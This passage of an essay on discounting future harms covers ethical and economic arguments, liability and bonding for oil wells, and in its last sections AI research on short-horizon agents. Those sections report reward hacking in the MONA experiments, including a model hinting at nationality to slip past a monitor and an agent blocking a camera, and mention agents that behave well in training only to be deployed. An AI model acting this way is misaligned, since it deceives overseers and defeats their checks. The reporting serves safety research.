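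The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that rational agents "get to care about whatever the hell they want". Maximising expected value does not require a discount rate, so an agent that neglects the far future does so because of its preferences. PhilGoetz granted that an agent could care more about later times than earlier ones, but doubted that anybody would build one. An agent that weights time by some rule would have to discount exponentially and neglect the far future, discount in another way and be inconsistent, or not discount at all. Without discounting, the interests of people in the distant future could overwhelm those of people alive now.

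Steve Rayhawk, another commenter, objected to using investment returns as evidence for the discount rate. Investors who demand a 7 per cent return may care less about later value, or they may value money now because they can invest it and have more later. Either motive would produce the same market behaviour, so one cannot tell from the return how much anyone cares about the future. Rayhawk also objected that the proof of inconsistency applies only to agents whose weights always depend on the delay from the present. An agent whose weights depend on calendar dates can use any schedule and remain consistent, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem confirms. For example, it could favour the next century and treat all later centuries alike.

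The mathematics still holds after these replies, but there is much less reason to accept its conclusion. If exponential discounting implies indifference to everything after the next few centuries, it is reasonable to treat that as evidence against it.

### The Ramsey formula

Governments usually discount money or consumption instead of well-being. Consumption here includes things that people do not buy, such as clean air. The standard formula for its discount rate goes back to Ramsey's 1928 article on saving:

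r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra unit falls to a half if η is 1 and to a quarter if η is 2.

Suppose a government can give up k units of consumption now to provide one extra unit in year t. Pure time preference multiplies the weight of well-being in year t by exp(−δt). By then, growth has multiplied consumption by exp(gt), so the extra unit adds only exp(−ηgt) times as much well-being as it would today. The exchange is worthwhile if k is less than the product of these two factors, exp(−(δ + ηg)t), which means that future consumption is discounted at a rate of δ + ηg.

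The formula became controversial because of Stern's climate review, which recommended much larger early emissions cuts than the economist William Nordhaus did. Greaves attributes almost all of this disagreement to their discount rates. The table shows their assumptions and the effect of swapping their rates of pure time preference.

| Assumptions | δ | η | g | Total rate | Weight after 40 years | Weight after 100 years |
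|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 0.19 | 0.017 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.11 | 0.004 |

A loss of money in 100 years therefore has about 25 per cent of the weight of the same loss today for Stern, and 0.4 per cent for Nordhaus. Nordhaus used different values at different times, and Greaves lists a δ of 1 per cent and a total rate of 5 per cent for him. With the figures in the table, pure time preference accounts for only about a third of the gap between the total rates. The rest comes from different assumptions about how much richer later people will be and how much less a given loss matters to richer people. Stern's 0.1 per cent represents the risk of extinction, so it is not time preference in the strict sense.

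The choice of η also affects how we judge transfers between people alive today. Suppose a government takes money from someone with £50,000 and gives it to someone with £20,000, but some is lost on the way. The transfer is worthwhile if less than 60 per cent is lost when η is 1, or less than 84 per cent when η is 2. Stern and a co-author made this argument against Nordhaus, who had discussed an η of 3. At that value, a transfer to someone with a fifth of the giver's resources would be worthwhile even if more than 99 per cent were lost. Anyone who discounts heavily because later people will be richer should therefore also support large transfers to the poor today.

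The growth term depends on who suffers the loss. If consumption falls by 1 per cent a year and η is 2, the term is −2 per cent, so with no pure time preference a loss of money in year 40 counts for more than twice as much as the same loss now. Parfit objected that even if people become richer on average, some will be no richer than people today, and an average growth rate discounts their losses too. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that it is fairer to leave these people's needs to their rich contemporaries, just as today's billionaires can help today's poor at less sacrifice than the Victorians could have. This reply is reasonable for lasting poverty but not for deaths from a dam failure, because rich contemporaries cannot help people who have already died.

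Plan A's numbers are units of value, so the growth term does not apply to them. With only Nordhaus's pure time preference of 1.5 per cent, Plan A is worth about −1. If the numbers were sums of money and the planner used his total rate of 5.5 per cent, Plan A would be worth 7.8 and Plan B would still be slightly better.

### The case for equal weight

The main argument against pure time preference between generations is that a person's date of birth has no bearing on how much their suffering matters. Mogensen, in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, points out that this view is much more widespread than British utilitarianism, to which Nordhaus attributed it. Utilitarianism judges actions by the total well-being they produce. John Rawls, probably its best-known critic in the twentieth century, also rejected pure time preference. Caney, another critic, rejects it too, arguing that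 living later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing.

Parfit and Cowen compared distance in time with distance in space. Nobody thinks a harm matters less by some percentage for every yard between the victim and the person who causes it. If distance in space does not matter in itself, the claim that distance in time does seems to need a special explanation.

Cowen also argued against pure time preference from the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose that Sarah could live either now or a century from now, that her life would go slightly better if she lived later, and that nobody else would be affected. By the Pareto principle, the later life is better. But at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a later life containing 80 units of well-being counts for about 29, compared with 79 for the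 earlier life, so pure time preference favours the earlier life even though it is worse for Sarah and better for no one.

Broome objects that people at different dates would rank the same outcomes differently. This objection is also stronger against time preference than against discounting for extinction, because later generations can disagree without learning anything new.

Mogensen accepts that later people have the same moral status as present people, but denies that this settles how much priority present people must give to later people's well-being. He cares more about his wife than about strangers, without thinking that she has a higher moral status or that everyone else should care more about her too. Philosophers call a reason for such partiality agent-relative, because it depends on who is acting. The arguments from impartiality show that later well-being is no less valuable in itself,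 but they leave open whether present people may give some of it less priority for agent-relative reasons.

### Infinite futures

A more technical argument for discounting starts from the possibility that the future has no end. The undiscounted total of well-being is then infinite whether every generation has 1 unit or 2, so comparing totals cannot show that the future with 2 units is better. With a constant discount factor below 1, both totals are finite and the second is twice the first.

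In the 1960s, the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond proved that the difficulty also arises without adding up benefits across generations. Koopmans showed that any ranking of infinite futures that meets several plausible conditions must favour earlier benefits, at least in some cases. Diamond showed that no complete ranking can treat generations equally, count every improvement as an improvement and be continuous, which roughly means ranking very similar futures similarly.

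Equal treatment requires that a single benefit of 1 be just as good in year 1,000 or year 1,000,000 as it is today. But the later the benefit comes, the longer the future with it is identical to the future without it. If continuity means that two futures are nearly equal in value whenever they are identical for long enough, a benefit that comes late enough must be worth almost nothing. By equal treatment, the same benefit must then be worth almost nothing today, which contradicts the requirement that every improvement counts.

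This version of continuity assumes that events far enough in the future hardly matter, so someone who favours treating generations equally has little reason to accept it. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete and impartial ranking is possible under a different continuity condition. Others reply that humanity will eventually die out, so real futures are finite.

For practical purposes, the best reply comes from the economist Partha Dasgupta, who argues that even if infinite futures require some pure time preference, any positive rate will do, however small. Greaves notes that the theorems would give no reason to object to a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year. At that rate, Plan A's later loss keeps almost all its weight. The planner can also compare Plan A with Plan B by adding up the differences between them, which end in year 40, without needing a finite total for the whole future.

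### How much the present must give up

Kenneth Arrow argued that giving all generations equal weight would demand too much of people alive now. If each unit the present generation gives up provides a small benefit to each of infinitely many later generations, and all generations count equally, then almost any sacrifice is worthwhile. Arrow calculated that, on plausible assumptions, people would have to save at least two thirds of their income, which he found unacceptable.

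The Ramsey formula shows where such a figure comes from. In a simple economy with a constant population, let capital earn a constant return ρ and let saving be the only source of growth. Under the best savings plan, the return equals the discount rate, so ρ = δ + ηg. If people save a share s of their income, consumption grows at g = sρ. Combining the two gives

s = (ρ − δ)/(ηρ)

The table shows the best savings rate for a return of 5 per cent.

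| η | No pure time preference | Pure time preference of 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 47% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 33% | 23% |

With an η of 1.5, the model gives Arrow's figure of two thirds. Pure time preference lowers this figure, but so does a higher η, which gives less weight to benefits for people who will be richer. Several economists prefer raising η because it addresses the apparent problem with the sacrifice, which is that poorer people would be making it for richer ones. Technical progress, which this model leaves out, also reduces the need to save.

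Cowen and Parfit replied that later well-being can matter equally even if nobody has to maximise the total. Most people think they may keep some of their income even though strangers need it more, and they do not conclude that strangers matter less. Limiting how much anyone has to give up addresses Arrow's problem directly. Defenders of discounting can answer that their formula represents what a society should do after allowing for such limits, not how good each outcome is. But a discount rate applies whatever the size of the sacrifice. The planner gives up 2 by choosing Plan B, so no plausible limit on sacrifice would justify choosing Plan A, yet Plan A still ranks higher at a high enough discount rate.

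### Obligations to nearer people

Stern rejects pure time preference and found only one ethical argument for it at all persuasive, that people may care more about those who are closer to them. Mogensen develops this into what he calls discounting for kinship. The next generation consists of present people's children, nephews and nieces, and the one after that consists of their grandchildren and the grandchildren of their siblings. According to common-sense morality, people may favour their relatives, but less so as the relation becomes more distant. Kinship usually weakens over time, so a discount rate can serve as a rough measure of it.

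One of Parfit's two objections to using this argument for an ordinary discount rate is that special relationships do not matter when the issue is whether to inflict grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, because it seems much worse to turn a runaway trolley onto one's own child than onto a stranger. He also points out that a large policy changes who is later born, so after a few centuries it may be hard to say that the policy made anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been. The trolley case shows that kinship can make it worse to cause a harm, but not that a smaller benefit to oneself can justify causing a stranger's death, which is the kind of comparison that Plan A involves.

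Parfit's second objection is that a constant rate eventually gives descendants less weight than strangers alive today, although people owe some concern to both. At 1.5 per cent a year, someone living in 500 years gets a weight of about 1/1,710. To justify this by kinship, present people would have to value one of their own group more than 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen agrees that this is too much and suggests the weight should never fall below about 1/500. The rate must therefore decline, which makes society's preferences inconsistent over time. He considers this acceptable because each generation consists of different people, with different loyalties, from the last.

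An individual's family is also only a small part of humanity. A rich country choosing between helping poor people abroad now and protecting poor people abroad from later climate change may have no closer ties to one group than to the other. Mogensen replies that present people may have reasons together that they lack separately. In his example, Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and Hiroko and Nadezhda can save two of them only by acting together. Hiroko alone has no reason to save Nadezhda's daughter rather than the stranger, and Nadezhda alone has no reason to save Hiroko's son rather than the stranger. Yet together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, everyone alive today may together have more reason to help the next generation than later ones.

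This argument supports much less discounting than economists commonly use. Because the weight it gives future people never approaches zero, a large enough future population can still outweigh the present, so Mogensen concludes that the argument does not prevent the excessive sacrifices Arrow described. The argument also has little effect over forty years, because many people who will live in the valley in year 40 are alive now, and most of the others will be their children and grandchildren. Even if concern halved every thirty years, the loss would keep about 40 per cent of its weight and Plan A would be worth 2.1.

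Beard and Kaczmarek's account of how people's relationship with time can justify discounting differs from Joseph Heath's. It rests on the fact that causes only work forwards. People in the future cannot help people alive today, but they can receive help both from the present and from each other. Beard and Kaczmarek compare this to two collapsed mineshafts, A and B, connected by a tunnel that people can use only from A to B. Miners trapped in A depend entirely on helpers in A, while those in B can get help from both shafts. If helpers in A gave everyone equal attention, the miners in B would get more help in total, so Beard and Kaczmarek think helpers in A should give priority to their own shaft.

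Beard and Kaczmarek also think that a duty to help is stronger when few others could step in. If either of two miners could rescue a third, each has a stronger duty to help than any one of 200 miners who could together rescue 100. This part of their argument for a later loss can also increase what the present owes to the future. If a dam fails without warning in year 40, only the planner who chose its design could have prevented it. By their reasoning, this planner has an especially strong duty to the people living below the dam. They leave open what people today should do when they are very confident that later people will be able to help but won't.

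Beard and Kaczmarek discuss an example by the philosopher Harry Lloyd that separates time from most other considerations. Betty is in a bunker and can disable only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Any constant pure time preference above about 0.26 per cent a year favours saving the 5,000. Lloyd defends this choice partly because Betty and the 5,000 can influence more of the same future, and so share more potential moral burdens. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that shared burdens create ties that justify favouring some people over others. A divorced father may share more responsibilities with his former wife than with their daughter, but he should clearly rescue the daughter first.

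Some philosophers discount later people because their existence depends on what people do now. In Dasgupta's example, someone can either save a dying person, who would then live another fifty happy years, or create a new person who would live fifty equally happy years. Many people think saving the living person is more important. On the strictest version of this view, only people who already exist matter, so the discount rate would be their death rate, currently about 0.8 per cent a year. At that rate, Plan A's loss after forty years keeps about 73 per cent of its weight, and Plan B is still much better. Dasgupta's example is also about whether to create someone, but a dam failure injures people who exist by the time it happens.

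### Official discount rates

The Green Book, the British government's guide to assessing the costs and benefits of policies, sets a standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent. According to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, this combines 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe and 2 per cent for growth, with an η of 1. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which accompanies the February 2026 edition, keeps 3.5 per cent for short-term proposals. The rate falls to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. For very long projects, analysts also test the result without pure time preference.

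Since 2018, according to HM Treasury, these calculations have stopped after 125 years. An effect in year 125 has about 2.7 per cent of the weight it would have today, and later effects have none. The government therefore combines gradual discounting with a cut-off, though one far later than the planner's year 10. Even a small weight can matter if the harm is very large or continues for thousands of years, as it can with nuclear waste.

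After stakeholders raised concerns about the discounting rules, HM Treasury (2025) committed to an independent review. It published the conclusions on 30 June 2026 and has also published its response in the *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026).

United States federal agencies assess regulations under the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. The 2003 version requires them to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent, and allows an additional calculation at a lower positive rate if a regulation has important effects on later generations. The 2023 version set a main rate of 2 per cent, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version.

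If Plan A's numbers were money, it would be worth 4.7 under the British rules, 3.9 at the lower American rate and 8.7 at the higher one. Only the 7 per cent rate would make it better than Plan B, and that rate estimates the pre-tax return on private capital, not how much later people count. If the planner chose Plan A and invested the extra 2 at 7 per cent, the investment would grow to about 30 by year 40, more than the expected loss of 20. This comparison can blur Greaves's distinction between asking whether a project is better than consuming the money now and asking whether another investment would be better still. A high market return is relevant to the second question, but, as with Parfit's compensation plan, it helps the people in the valley only if somebody pays them, and money cannot compensate those who have died.

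### A sudden cut-off and a gradual decline

A social discount rate gives a loss gradually less weight the later it occurs. The rate would have to exceed 200 per cent a year to cut that weight to a tenth between year 9 and year 11, and even that would only approximate a cut-off at year 10. Officials who choose a discount rate also have to say what it represents, so critics can dispute each part of it. A planner's reward horizon may depend only on when a contract ends or a company sells a mine, without anyone having considered how much weight to give later harms.

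Most defences of discounting do not justify such a cut-off. The growth term depends on how rich later people will be, and the planner's departure does not make anyone in the valley richer. The theorems about infinite futures require at most a tiny discount rate. Kinship does not support the cut-off either, since the planner's own children may live below the dam and their safety would still not affect its rewards. Beard and Kaczmarek's argument applies only to the extent that other people can take over preventing the harm after the planner leaves.

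The argument from excessive sacrifice partly applies to officials and managers. Holding them personally responsible for the rest of their lives for everything that follows from their decisions would be unreasonable, so a time limit on their liability may be fair. But this limits only their penalty, and gives them no reason to ignore later losses when they compare plans on other people's behalf.

The view that rationality does not restrict people's aims applies to a planner that cares only about its own rewards just as it does to an impatient person. Cowen's defence of the impatient person does not extend to the planner, because it relies on that person getting what they themselves prefer. People in the valley in year 40 may have had no say in the government's discount rate or the date the planner's rewards stopped, and some of them will not have been born when both were set.

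## Making later losses count for the decision-maker

A planner whose rewards stop in year 10 will not count the loss in year 40 unless somebody changes those rewards. A regulator or someone else acting for the people below the dam can make the planner pay early, while payments still affect its rewards, or keep some of its money at risk until year 40. Designers of artificial agents sometimes do the opposite, keeping the agent short-sighted and leaving the long-run judgement to somebody else.

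### Charges and later liability

Suppose a regulator charges the planner 20, the whole expected loss, in year 0 for choosing Plan A. Plan A is then worth 10 − 20 = −10 to the planner, and Plan B is still worth 8. The planner's horizon no longer matters, because none of the expected loss is left to pay after year 0.

Any charge above 2 would lead to the same choice between these two plans, but a low charge can make a harmful plan look worthwhile elsewhere. On a richer site where the same risky dam would yield 15, a charge of 3 leaves Plan A worth 12 to the planner, although its true value is −5. The charge should also fall if the planner makes the dam safer, because a planner charged 20 whatever it does has no reason to spend 5 on removing the risk.

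The weakness of a charge is that the regulator has to estimate the risk in advance. If it thinks the chance of failure is 0.1 per cent, it charges 1, and the planner chooses Plan A.

Liability avoids this problem because a court can wait until year 40 and see whether the dam fails. The expected cost to the agent is then

p · s · w · min(L, a)

Here p is the chance of the loss, s is the chance that the agent is still there to be sued, w is the weight the agent now gives to year 40, L is the loss, and a is the agent's assets. The agent chooses Plan B only if this cost is above 2.

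| The agent's position in year 40 | Expected cost | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Still there, gives year 40 full weight, can pay 1,000 | 20 | −10 |
| The same, but has assets of 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Can pay 1,000, but discounts at 5% a year | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Can pay 1,000, discounts at 5%, and has an even chance of having closed down | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Stopped counting anything after year 10 | 0 | 10 |

Discounting at 5 per cent alone leaves Plan B slightly better for the agent. An even chance of closing down alone would leave Plan B much better, because Plan A would be worth 0. When both apply, Plan A is better for the agent. A court could double the damages to make up for agents that have disappeared, but this would affect only agents that can pay more than 1,000. An agent with assets of 100 loses 100 whether the court awards 1,000 or a million.

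### Deferred pay and clawbacks

A company can extend a manager's reward horizon by holding back pay until the results are known. Suppose the planner receives its whole reward in year 40, and only if the dam has not failed. Plan A is then worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 and Plan B is worth 8, so the planner still chooses Plan A. Discounting the year-40 reward doesn't change this choice, because it shrinks both values by the same proportion.

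The planner can lose only what it was going to earn, so holding back its full reward would change its choice only if the chance of failure were above 20 per cent. To make the planner bear an expected loss of 20, the company would have to hold back 1,000, a hundred times what Plan A yields.

Under a clawback, the company pays at once and takes the money back if things go wrong. Clawbacks have the same limit, and the manager may have spent the money by then. They also tend to cover short periods. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules in 2022 that require listed companies to recover excess bonuses from the previous three years if they have to correct their accounts.

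Deferred pay and clawbacks suit losses that are fairly likely and come soon, such as those that follow when reported profits turn out to be false. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that executives seem to respond to the dates on which they can sell their shares, so moving those dates back probably changes some decisions, but it would do little about a 2 per cent risk of a loss in forty years.

### Bonds and compulsory insurance

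A bond is money that an operator deposits before it starts work, or a guarantee that it buys from another company. The operator gets the deposit back if it cleans up the site and causes no harm. Unlike liability, a bond still covers harm after the operator has sold the site or gone bankrupt, but only up to the bond's amount. A bond of 100 gives the owner of Plan A an expected cost of 2, just as liability does for an owner with assets of 100. A bond of 1,000 would raise the expected cost to the full 20.

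Large bonds are costly because the operator could have used the money elsewhere, perhaps earning 10 per cent a year or more. Suppose the chance of failure is only 0.1 per cent, so Plan A is worth 9 and is the better plan. If tying up 1,000 for forty years costs the operator even 10 in total, Plan A is worth −1 to the operator, which then chooses Plan B. The effect is stronger for a planner whose rewards stop in year 10. A refund in year 40 is worth nothing to this planner, so it treats the whole deposit as a charge, and a bond of only 3 would make it reject Plan A.

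Regulators sometimes accept a company's promise to pay instead of a deposit, but such a promise is least reliable when the company is in financial trouble, which is when the public most needs it. The US surface mining law of 1977 requires coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land, but it lets regulators accept a promise from a financially strong company instead. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, three large producers that had relied on such promises, all filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016.

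Compulsory insurance brings in a company with enough money to pay for the harm. If the insurer charges the expected loss of 20 at the start, Plan A is worth −10 to an owner with only 100 in assets. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the dam and charge less if it is safer. If the premium does not depend on safety, insurance can make matters worse, because the owner no longer risks even its own 100.

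The owner also has to buy cover for all forty years at the start, and the insurer has to last that long. In the numerical example, the dam can fail only in year 40. An insurer that sold cover one year at a time would have nothing to charge for during the first ten years, so the planner would leave without having paid anything.

### Evidence from oil and gas wells

Oil and gas wells provide some of the best evidence on these methods. When a well stops producing, its owner has to seal, or "plug", it to keep it from leaking methane and contaminating groundwater. Unlike the cost of a dam failure, this cost is almost certain, but it comes due when the well no longer earns anything. An owner that sells the well or goes bankrupt first can avoid it.

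Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas administrative records to study a state law that, from 2001, required drillers to buy private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. If small companies had been taking risks because bankruptcy protected them, the law should have affected them much more than large companies, which could already pay. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), a summary of the study, reports that small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often in the two years after the law than in the two years before, while large drillers showed no meaningful change.

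The comparison with large drillers makes it less likely that something else, such as a general change in enforcement, caused the improvement. Better practice explains only part of the improvement, because many small drillers also cut production and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Boomhower also found that high-cost production fell, and some of that production may have done more harm than good.

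This is good evidence that making small companies insure themselves changes their behaviour. But the violations happened within a few years, so the study is weaker evidence about losses that come decades later.

The cover has also proved far too small to pay for the clean-up. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that a Texas operator with 100 or more wells has to post a $250,000 bond, and that plugging one well costs $20,000 to $40,000. An operator with exactly 100 wells would have to pay at least $2 million to plug them all, so it saves at least $1.75 million by walking away and forfeiting the bond.

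Actual costs may be higher still. Resources for the Future's *Federal Orphaned Oil and Gas Well Program Provided Benefits* gives an average cost of $67,000 per site in six states, including Texas, with a handful of sites costing over $1 million. At that average, $250,000 would pay for fewer than four sites.

Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Texas had more than 159,000 inactive wells and a record backlog of over 11,000 "orphan" wells, whose operators had gone out of business. This is consistent with Boomhower's result, because an insurer can keep the worst operators out of the industry by refusing to cover them, even if the cover is too small to pay for cleaning up the other operators' wells.

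The federal government faces a similar gap on public land. In *Poisoned Wells*, the campaign group Public Citizen estimated that taxpayers could have to pay $2.9 billion to $17.7 billion because federal bonds were too low. The group was arguing for stricter rules, and the wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### Selling the liability

An owner can also avoid the cost by selling the well to a company that will never pay it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent changed operators in a typical year. Wells with little revenue left were more likely to be sold, often to smaller companies.

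Such sales can be useful, because a small company with low costs may be able to run an old well profitably. But *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The table compares wells from different kinds of sale with wells that large companies kept.

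| Idle well | Difference in the chance of plugging after five years |
|---|---|
| A small company kept it | About −4 points |
| A large company sold it to a small one | About −9 points |
| A small company sold it to another small one | About −13 points |

Owners choose which wells to sell, so some of the difference may come from the wells themselves. The pattern is still what one would expect if companies sold wells partly to avoid paying to plug them.

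One buyer of this kind was Remnant, an oil company that arrived in the New Mexico oil fields in 2015. According to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, it briefly raised production, filed for bankruptcy within four years and left behind 401 wells, many of them idle. By that stage a court can do little. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet said of a polluted oil field in Texas (Haynes Boone, *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve*, 2026).

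A government can respond by keeping the seller liable. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle*, earlier owners had to pay to close the wells after two US oil companies, Fieldwood and Cox, went bankrupt. In the numerical example, a rule like this would keep the planner's money at risk after the mine's sale in year 10. Such a rule also gives sellers a reason to check whether the buyer can pay, or to demand a bond. Political support for such rules is less certain. The Trump administration withdrew a 2024 federal bonding rule in 2025.

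Another approach is to collect the money while wells are still producing. The Ohio River Valley Institute's *Filling the Hole Part II* (2025) proposes a fee on current production and cites an estimate of $271 billion for closing every existing US well. The think tank prefers a regional or national fee because about 30 per cent of the cost falls in states such as California, Michigan and Illinois, which have relatively little production left to tax. Such a fee could pay for the clean-up, but it gives a company little reason to plug its own wells, because the company pays the same whether it plugs them or not.

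### Changing the rewards of an artificial agent

The designer of an artificial agent can set its rewards directly, but the cap on losses causes the same problem as it does for companies. In the example, the AI assistant with a budget of 10 and one round left prefers the extreme answer because it cannot lose more than 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that increasing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user has no effect, because the assistant already loses its whole budget in that case.

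Rewarding a different outcome can work. They prove that a designer can rule out a bad outcome if the agent has two actions with no possible outcomes in common. Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral, while the extreme answer leaves the user either satisfied or very dissatisfied, so a designer can reward the neutral outcome without also rewarding the extreme answer. The extreme answer is worth 9 to the assistant and asking is worth 1, so the bonus for the neutral outcome has to be above 8.

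With this solution, the assistant now asks for more detail, which has a true expected reward of only 1, compared with 4.5 for the extreme answer and 7 for the moderate one. The designer would prefer the moderate answer, but a bonus for satisfied users would raise the expected reward of the extreme answer more, because it succeeds more often.

According to the paper, the designer could not rule out the worst outcome at low budgets if asking were impossible. This claim seems too strong for the one-round example. If a dissatisfied user were worth slightly more than zero to the assistant, the moderate answer would be worth more than 9, and the assistant would choose it. But the designer would then be rewarding the assistant for dissatisfying people, which could cause trouble in other situations.

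These problems arise because the designer in the model can reward outcomes but not actions. A designer who could see which answer the assistant was about to give could penalize it for the extreme one, as the regulator charges for Plan A.

A longer horizon can also lead the decision-maker to choose the safe action, as it does in the assistant example somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is proportional to the value of the remaining rounds divided by how much safer the safe action is. If the difference in safety is half as large, about twice as many extra rounds are needed, so rare disasters require the largest extensions.

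The same effect can lead an owner to choose Plan B over Plan A. An owner with assets of 100 is indifferent between the plans if nothing follows year 40. If a failure would also end a business that was going to earn another 50, the expected cost of Plan A rises from 2 to 3 and the owner chooses Plan B. The owner does this to protect its own future rather than the people in the valley. If it could pay nothing and stay in business after a failure, a longer horizon would give it no reason to prefer Plan B.

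### Leaving the long run to an overseer

An agent that cares about year 40 has a reason to prevent the loss, but also a reason to interfere with whatever measures it. An owner who will have to pay if inspectors find damage might repair the dam or mislead the inspectors. Some AI researchers consider the risk of such interference serious enough that they would prefer the agent not to care about later results at all.

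*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that keeps acting indefinitely but always plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never puts effort into a new capability whose benefits would come after that point, so people can more easily predict what its actions might lead to. Mistakes in its goals about the far future also have no immediate effect on safety, and the agent would be easier to defeat if it came into conflict with people. However, these advantages don't give the agent a reason to avoid harm beyond its horizon.

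*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines a short reward horizon with someone else's foresight. The method addresses "reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless allows a later one to earn a high reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

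immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and the agent receives it immediately. An overseer who foresaw Plan A's loss would give it an approval of −20. The agent would then value Plan A at 10 − 20 = −10, the same as with a charge of 20.

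Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It can still gain by influencing the present reward and approval, for example by making a bad action look promising to the overseer.

### Three experiments

The researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests they had kept back. MONA used the same rewards without letting the second step influence the first. The model then earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

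The researchers told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that it would have room to improve. They accept that this may have affected what it learned.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's results became much worse, while those of the model trained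 with MONA were unaffected.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, while an agent with a horizon of one step did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking.

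### What a short horizon costs

The overseer must not base its approval on what actually happens. In the loan setting, the researchers tried scoring each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and then checking the result. The hints about nationality returned because summaries containing them led to better results. Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hint and correctly forecast a high reward without telling the overseer why.

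An overseer's own forecast is safer but limits the agent to plans that the overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually detect and correct, but proposed it for much more capable ones.

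MONA also doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do in a single step. In the programming setting, the model could still write a program that simply contained the expected answers. The designer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Choosing Plan A is a single step, so avoiding it depends on whether the overseer knows about the 2 per cent.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Heath (2026) studied what happens when the approval comes from a program that has learned to imitate a good overseer. The first two rows of the table show results the original team released, and the third shows Heath's best result.

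| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained it for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agent might have become useful or learned to cheat.

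### The button

The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* uses an example to explain why designers might want an agent to ignore later losses. An agent can press a button that gives it a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts both episodes would get 1 − 10 = −9 from pressing, so it doesn't press, while an agent that counts only the present episode presses to get the reward of 1.

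Refusing is the sensible choice for most purposes. But the designers worry that an agent willing to give up reward now for more later might also behave well during training only so that people will deploy it, and then pursue aims of its own. An agent that always presses the button shows no sign of making such trades. However, it collects −9 in every episode after the first, and it would also choose Plan A. Designers who want this kind of agent have to prevent the later losses themselves.

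A short horizon does not guarantee that the agent presses, however. The essay gives several reasons:

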